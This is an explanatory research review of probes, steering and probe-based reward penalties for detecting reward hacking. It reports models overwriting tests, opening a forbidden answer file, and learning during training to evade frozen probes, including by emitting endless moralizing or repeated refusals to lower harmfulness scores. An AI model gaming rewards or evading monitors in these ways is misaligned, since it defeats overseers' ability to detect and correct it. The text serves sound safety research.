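A direction can also move without making the old probe useless. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a model to avoid harmful answers. The direction between the average activations for harmful and safe answers turned by about 50 degrees, but the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. A probe can still separate the two groups as long as they differ enough along its own direction.

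If a refitted linear probe also fails, the activations may still contain the information in a form no linear probe can detect. Suppose two numbers in the activations have the same sign when an answer is wrong (both 1 or both −1) and opposite signs when it is right. Each number averages zero for both wrong and right answers, so a linear probe can't tell the two groups apart. Multiplying the numbers separates the groups, because the product is 1 for wrong answers and −1 for right ones.

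Fel and colleagues found a case of this in an image classifier they trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using pictures in which the background always matched the kind of bird. They applied a method that removes linear information about the background at one layer. Afterwards, the original direction detected the background at that layer with an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe scored 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again.

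A frozen probe may also fail for reasons unrelated to the property it detects. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simple probes, which averaged over the whole response or used only its last token, were very sensitive to length, so responses easily escaped detection as they grew longer during training. The researchers switched to a probe that learns which tokens to give weight to.

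A refitted probe may succeed by detecting a different property than the original probe did. If researchers refit a correctness probe using the grader's verdicts as labels, the new probe will probably detect what the grader accepts, and its high accuracy will look like evidence that the model still represents which answers are correct.

### Changing the feature or the belief

A probe can't show whether a feature affects the model's answers, so researchers also use steering. When Wu and Tang suppressed their shortcut direction in a small Llama model, test-overwriting fell from 78.9 to 53.4 percent. It fell by a similar amount in Phi-4-mini.

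But pushing on a direction can change an answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Ravulapalli and Chadha steered a small model from early in its pretraining, on trials where it had picked the wrong word:

| What they steered toward | Errors repaired, out of 298 |
|---|---|
| The right word | 239 |
| The word that the probe chose | 56 |
| A random direction | 12 |

The model's answers clearly could depend on this direction, but the model had made all 298 errors without steering. Steering toward the probe's choice corrected some errors but also made some correct answers wrong. Accuracy over all trials fell slightly, from 25.5 to 23.8 percent, so counting only the corrected errors would have made the steering look helpful.

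In a similar experiment on real Python programs, steering the model with the clearest result toward the value the probe decoded repaired 49 percent of its errors. Steering it toward wrong content still repaired 33 percent, so much of the repair had little to do with the decoded value.

Fel and colleagues describe a more careful intervention, which swaps one coordinate between two examples:

*z*′ = *z* − (*z* · *v*) *v* + (*w* · *v*) *v*

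Here *v* is the feature's direction, with length 1, *z* is the activation for one example, and *w* is the activation for another. To test for grader-modeling, researchers could take the model's activation for the function that loses its sorting order and replace its value along the supposed acceptance direction with the value from a rejected program. If the model then stopped labeling the function correct, its answer would depend on that direction. Because the new value comes from a real example, it is less likely to push the model into a state that never occurs naturally, although its combination with the rest of the activation may still be unusual.

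The direction that best detects a feature isn't always the best one for changing it. Fel and colleagues trained a bird classifier to ignore a background direction and measured its accuracy on the group it handled worst, such as waterbirds on land. Accuracy was about 90 percent when the direction was the difference between average activations, compared with about 80 percent when it came from a probe.

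Researchers can also change what the model believes about its grader, as the contrastive documents did for o3, or suppress directions related to grading, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Both methods changed behavior, but neither identified a feature that represents only acceptance by the grader. Combining belief training with a probe could identify one. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that the tests check the order of a list, and another that they don't, then probe both copies as they read the function that loses the list's order. The activation of an acceptance feature should differ between the copies, while that of a correctness feature should stay the same. Because the training documents might affect the probe in other ways, the experiment would also need a pair of copies trained on documents about something irrelevant.

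### Looking where nothing is graded

If a feature represents whether code works, it should also respond to broken code in a user's casual question. A feature that represents what a particular test suite accepts may become inactive in that setting, as Mythos 5's awareness of graders mostly did in real work, or it may stop affecting the answer.

The test needs similar content in the graded and ungraded settings. A correctness feature may be inactive in a conversation about holiday plans only because there is no code to assess. A fair comparison would show the model the same program twice, once as a submission to a test suite and once as code that a friend has already decided to throw away.

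Neither outcome is conclusive. An acceptance feature might persist because the model treats every coding request as graded, or because training on tests has produced a broader feature for "people will be satisfied with this". A correctness feature might seem to disappear because researchers fitted the probe to only one kind of prompt. For instance, every prompt in Roger's dataset lists the tests, so a probe fitted to those prompts could rely on a comparison between the program and the listed tests, which would be impossible without the list.

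### Using the feature in training

Once researchers have a feature for hacking, they can lower the reward for attempts that activate it. Wu and Tang did this by changing an attempt's reward *r* to

*r*′ = *r* · (1 − *α* · *σ*(*z*))

whenever its shortcut score was above the average for its group. Here *z* is the number of standard deviations above that average, *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. A successful hack earned 3.5. With a score one standard deviation above average, it would still earn about 0.9 if *α* were 1, but it would lose about 1.6 if *α* were 2. This may explain why Phi-4-mini's hacking rate was 84.0 percent with *α* at 1 and 24.9 percent with *α* at 2.

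The paper describes taking the score at the last token of the prompt, but then every attempt in a group would have the same score and the penalty would disappear, so the experiment presumably took the score from the attempts themselves. A penalty based on Claude 4.5 Haiku's judgment of whether an attempt looked like a hack worked nearly as well, leaving a hacking rate of 31.6 percent, so a model's activations may add only a little when a hack is obvious from the text.

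Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target. A file contained the exact value, but the instructions told the model not to open it. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15 percent to 100 percent within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared.

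The researchers then subtracted a penalty from each attempt's reward, based on how strongly it activated a direction for forbidden actions. Peeking nearly vanished within about ten updates, and 96 to 98 percent of attempts ended in an honest solution. Penalizing a random direction had no such effect. Discarding attempts that involved peeking worked in only one of three runs.

The improvement carried over to chess puzzles, which had a forbidden file containing the best move. The original model looked at the file in 30 percent of puzzles, compared with 99 percent after ordinary training on the arithmetic game and at most 0.4 percent after training with the penalty.

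The "honest" solutions to the arithmetic game are not clearly honest, because the target was always the lowest number in the range. To earn the full reward reliably without peeking, the model had to learn this unstated rule, which is knowledge about what the grader accepts. The penalty discouraged only the shortcut that the researchers had labeled forbidden, so the model could still learn this one.

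### Training that defeats the probe

A penalty based on a probe gives the model two ways to improve its reward. It can stop hacking, or it can keep hacking in a way the probe misses. Which is more likely depends partly on how the score enters training. If *c* is the penalty for a probe score *s*, the gradient of the average penalty has two parts:

E[*c*(*s*) · ∇log *P*(answer)] + E[*c*′(*s*) · ∇*s*]

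Here E is the average over answers, *P* is the probability the model gives an answer, *c*′ is the rate at which the penalty changes with the score, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The first term reduces the penalty by making answers with high scores less likely. The second reduces it by changing the activations for a given answer, which can lower the score without changing the text.

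In the arithmetic game, both versions suppressed peeking, but they had very different effects on the probe. The table gives its accuracy after 150 updates, where 50 percent is chance:

| How the score entered training | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Only through the reward | 87–90% | 97–98% |
| Also through the activations | 57% | 97–98% |

The researchers tested these probes on attempts written by the original model, because the trained models hardly peeked any more. The results therefore show that the trained models still represented the forbidden action when they read about it, but not whether a probe would catch a new kind of hack that developed during training.

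Longer training can make the failure worse. When Fel's team trained a small Mistral model to avoid harmful answers by adjusting the activations that a probe used, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30 after 400 updates, meaning that it tended to rank harmful answers as safer than safe ones. Refitted probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.87. Part of the low penalty came from training inflating some activations past the limit where the penalty stopped counting them.

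*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a similar failure. During training, a frozen probe's average score fell for both harmful and harmless answers, until the harmful ones dropped below its cutoff. The two groups were still separable, and the directions of probes that the researchers kept retraining rotated by up to about 90 degrees to keep separating them.

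Keeping the probe's score out of the activation updates reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Fel and colleagues took the score from a frozen copy of the model, so training could not change the activations behind it. After a long run, the model wrote endless moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which received low harmfulness scores. Like the monitor in OpenAI's chain-of-thought experiment, a probe that affects the reward becomes part of the grader. Researchers who want independent evidence about what the model represents need probes that played no part in training and different labels to test them with.

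### Labels from outside the grader

All these tests require some answers whose correctness is known independently of the grader. Without them, researchers can't find the two accepted errors among the 100 programs. Steering toward "correct" requires examples that define the term. Where nothing is graded, there are no verdicts to use. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that methods that search activations for truth without labels may instead find a prominent but unrelated feature.

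The limits that Moya and colleagues proved for training records also apply to activations, since anyone with the records could compute the activations. A feature may well represent correctness, but researchers need outside knowledge to recognize that it does.

The labels also have to be very accurate, because accepted errors are rare. If the labels were wrong about 5 percent of correct programs, they would mark two or three of the 48 correct programs in the example as accepted errors, which is at least as many as there really are. A good correctness probe would then seem to fail on about half of the disagreements. Roger and colleagues faced a version of this problem. For most of their programming problems, they used GPT-4's solutions as the standard, which had an error rate just under 5 percent. Fake successes made up 5 percent of their untrusted training examples.

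A small number of well-chosen labels can be enough to tell the two kinds of feature apart. In Fel's bird experiment, all 2,066 training birds appeared on matching backgrounds, so the training labels could not show whether the classifier should use the bird or the background. The researchers found the background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. They then trained the whole network with a penalty for using that direction, and most versions of the penalty raised accuracy on the worst group from 51.6 percent to between 93 and 97.7 percent. The equivalent for code would be pairs of programs that differ in correctness but receive the same verdict from the grader.

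AI systems can supply some of this outside knowledge. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, using images in which every patient with the condition also had a chest drain, a tube used to treat it. They asked a Claude model which of the classifier's features marked something other than the disease, then trained the classifier to ignore those features. Several versions did at least as well on their worst-performing group of patients as a classifier trained on balanced data. Claude wasn't given labels showing which patients had drains, but the researchers used such labels to choose the 600 images from which they computed the directions, and to choose the training settings on another 100 patients.
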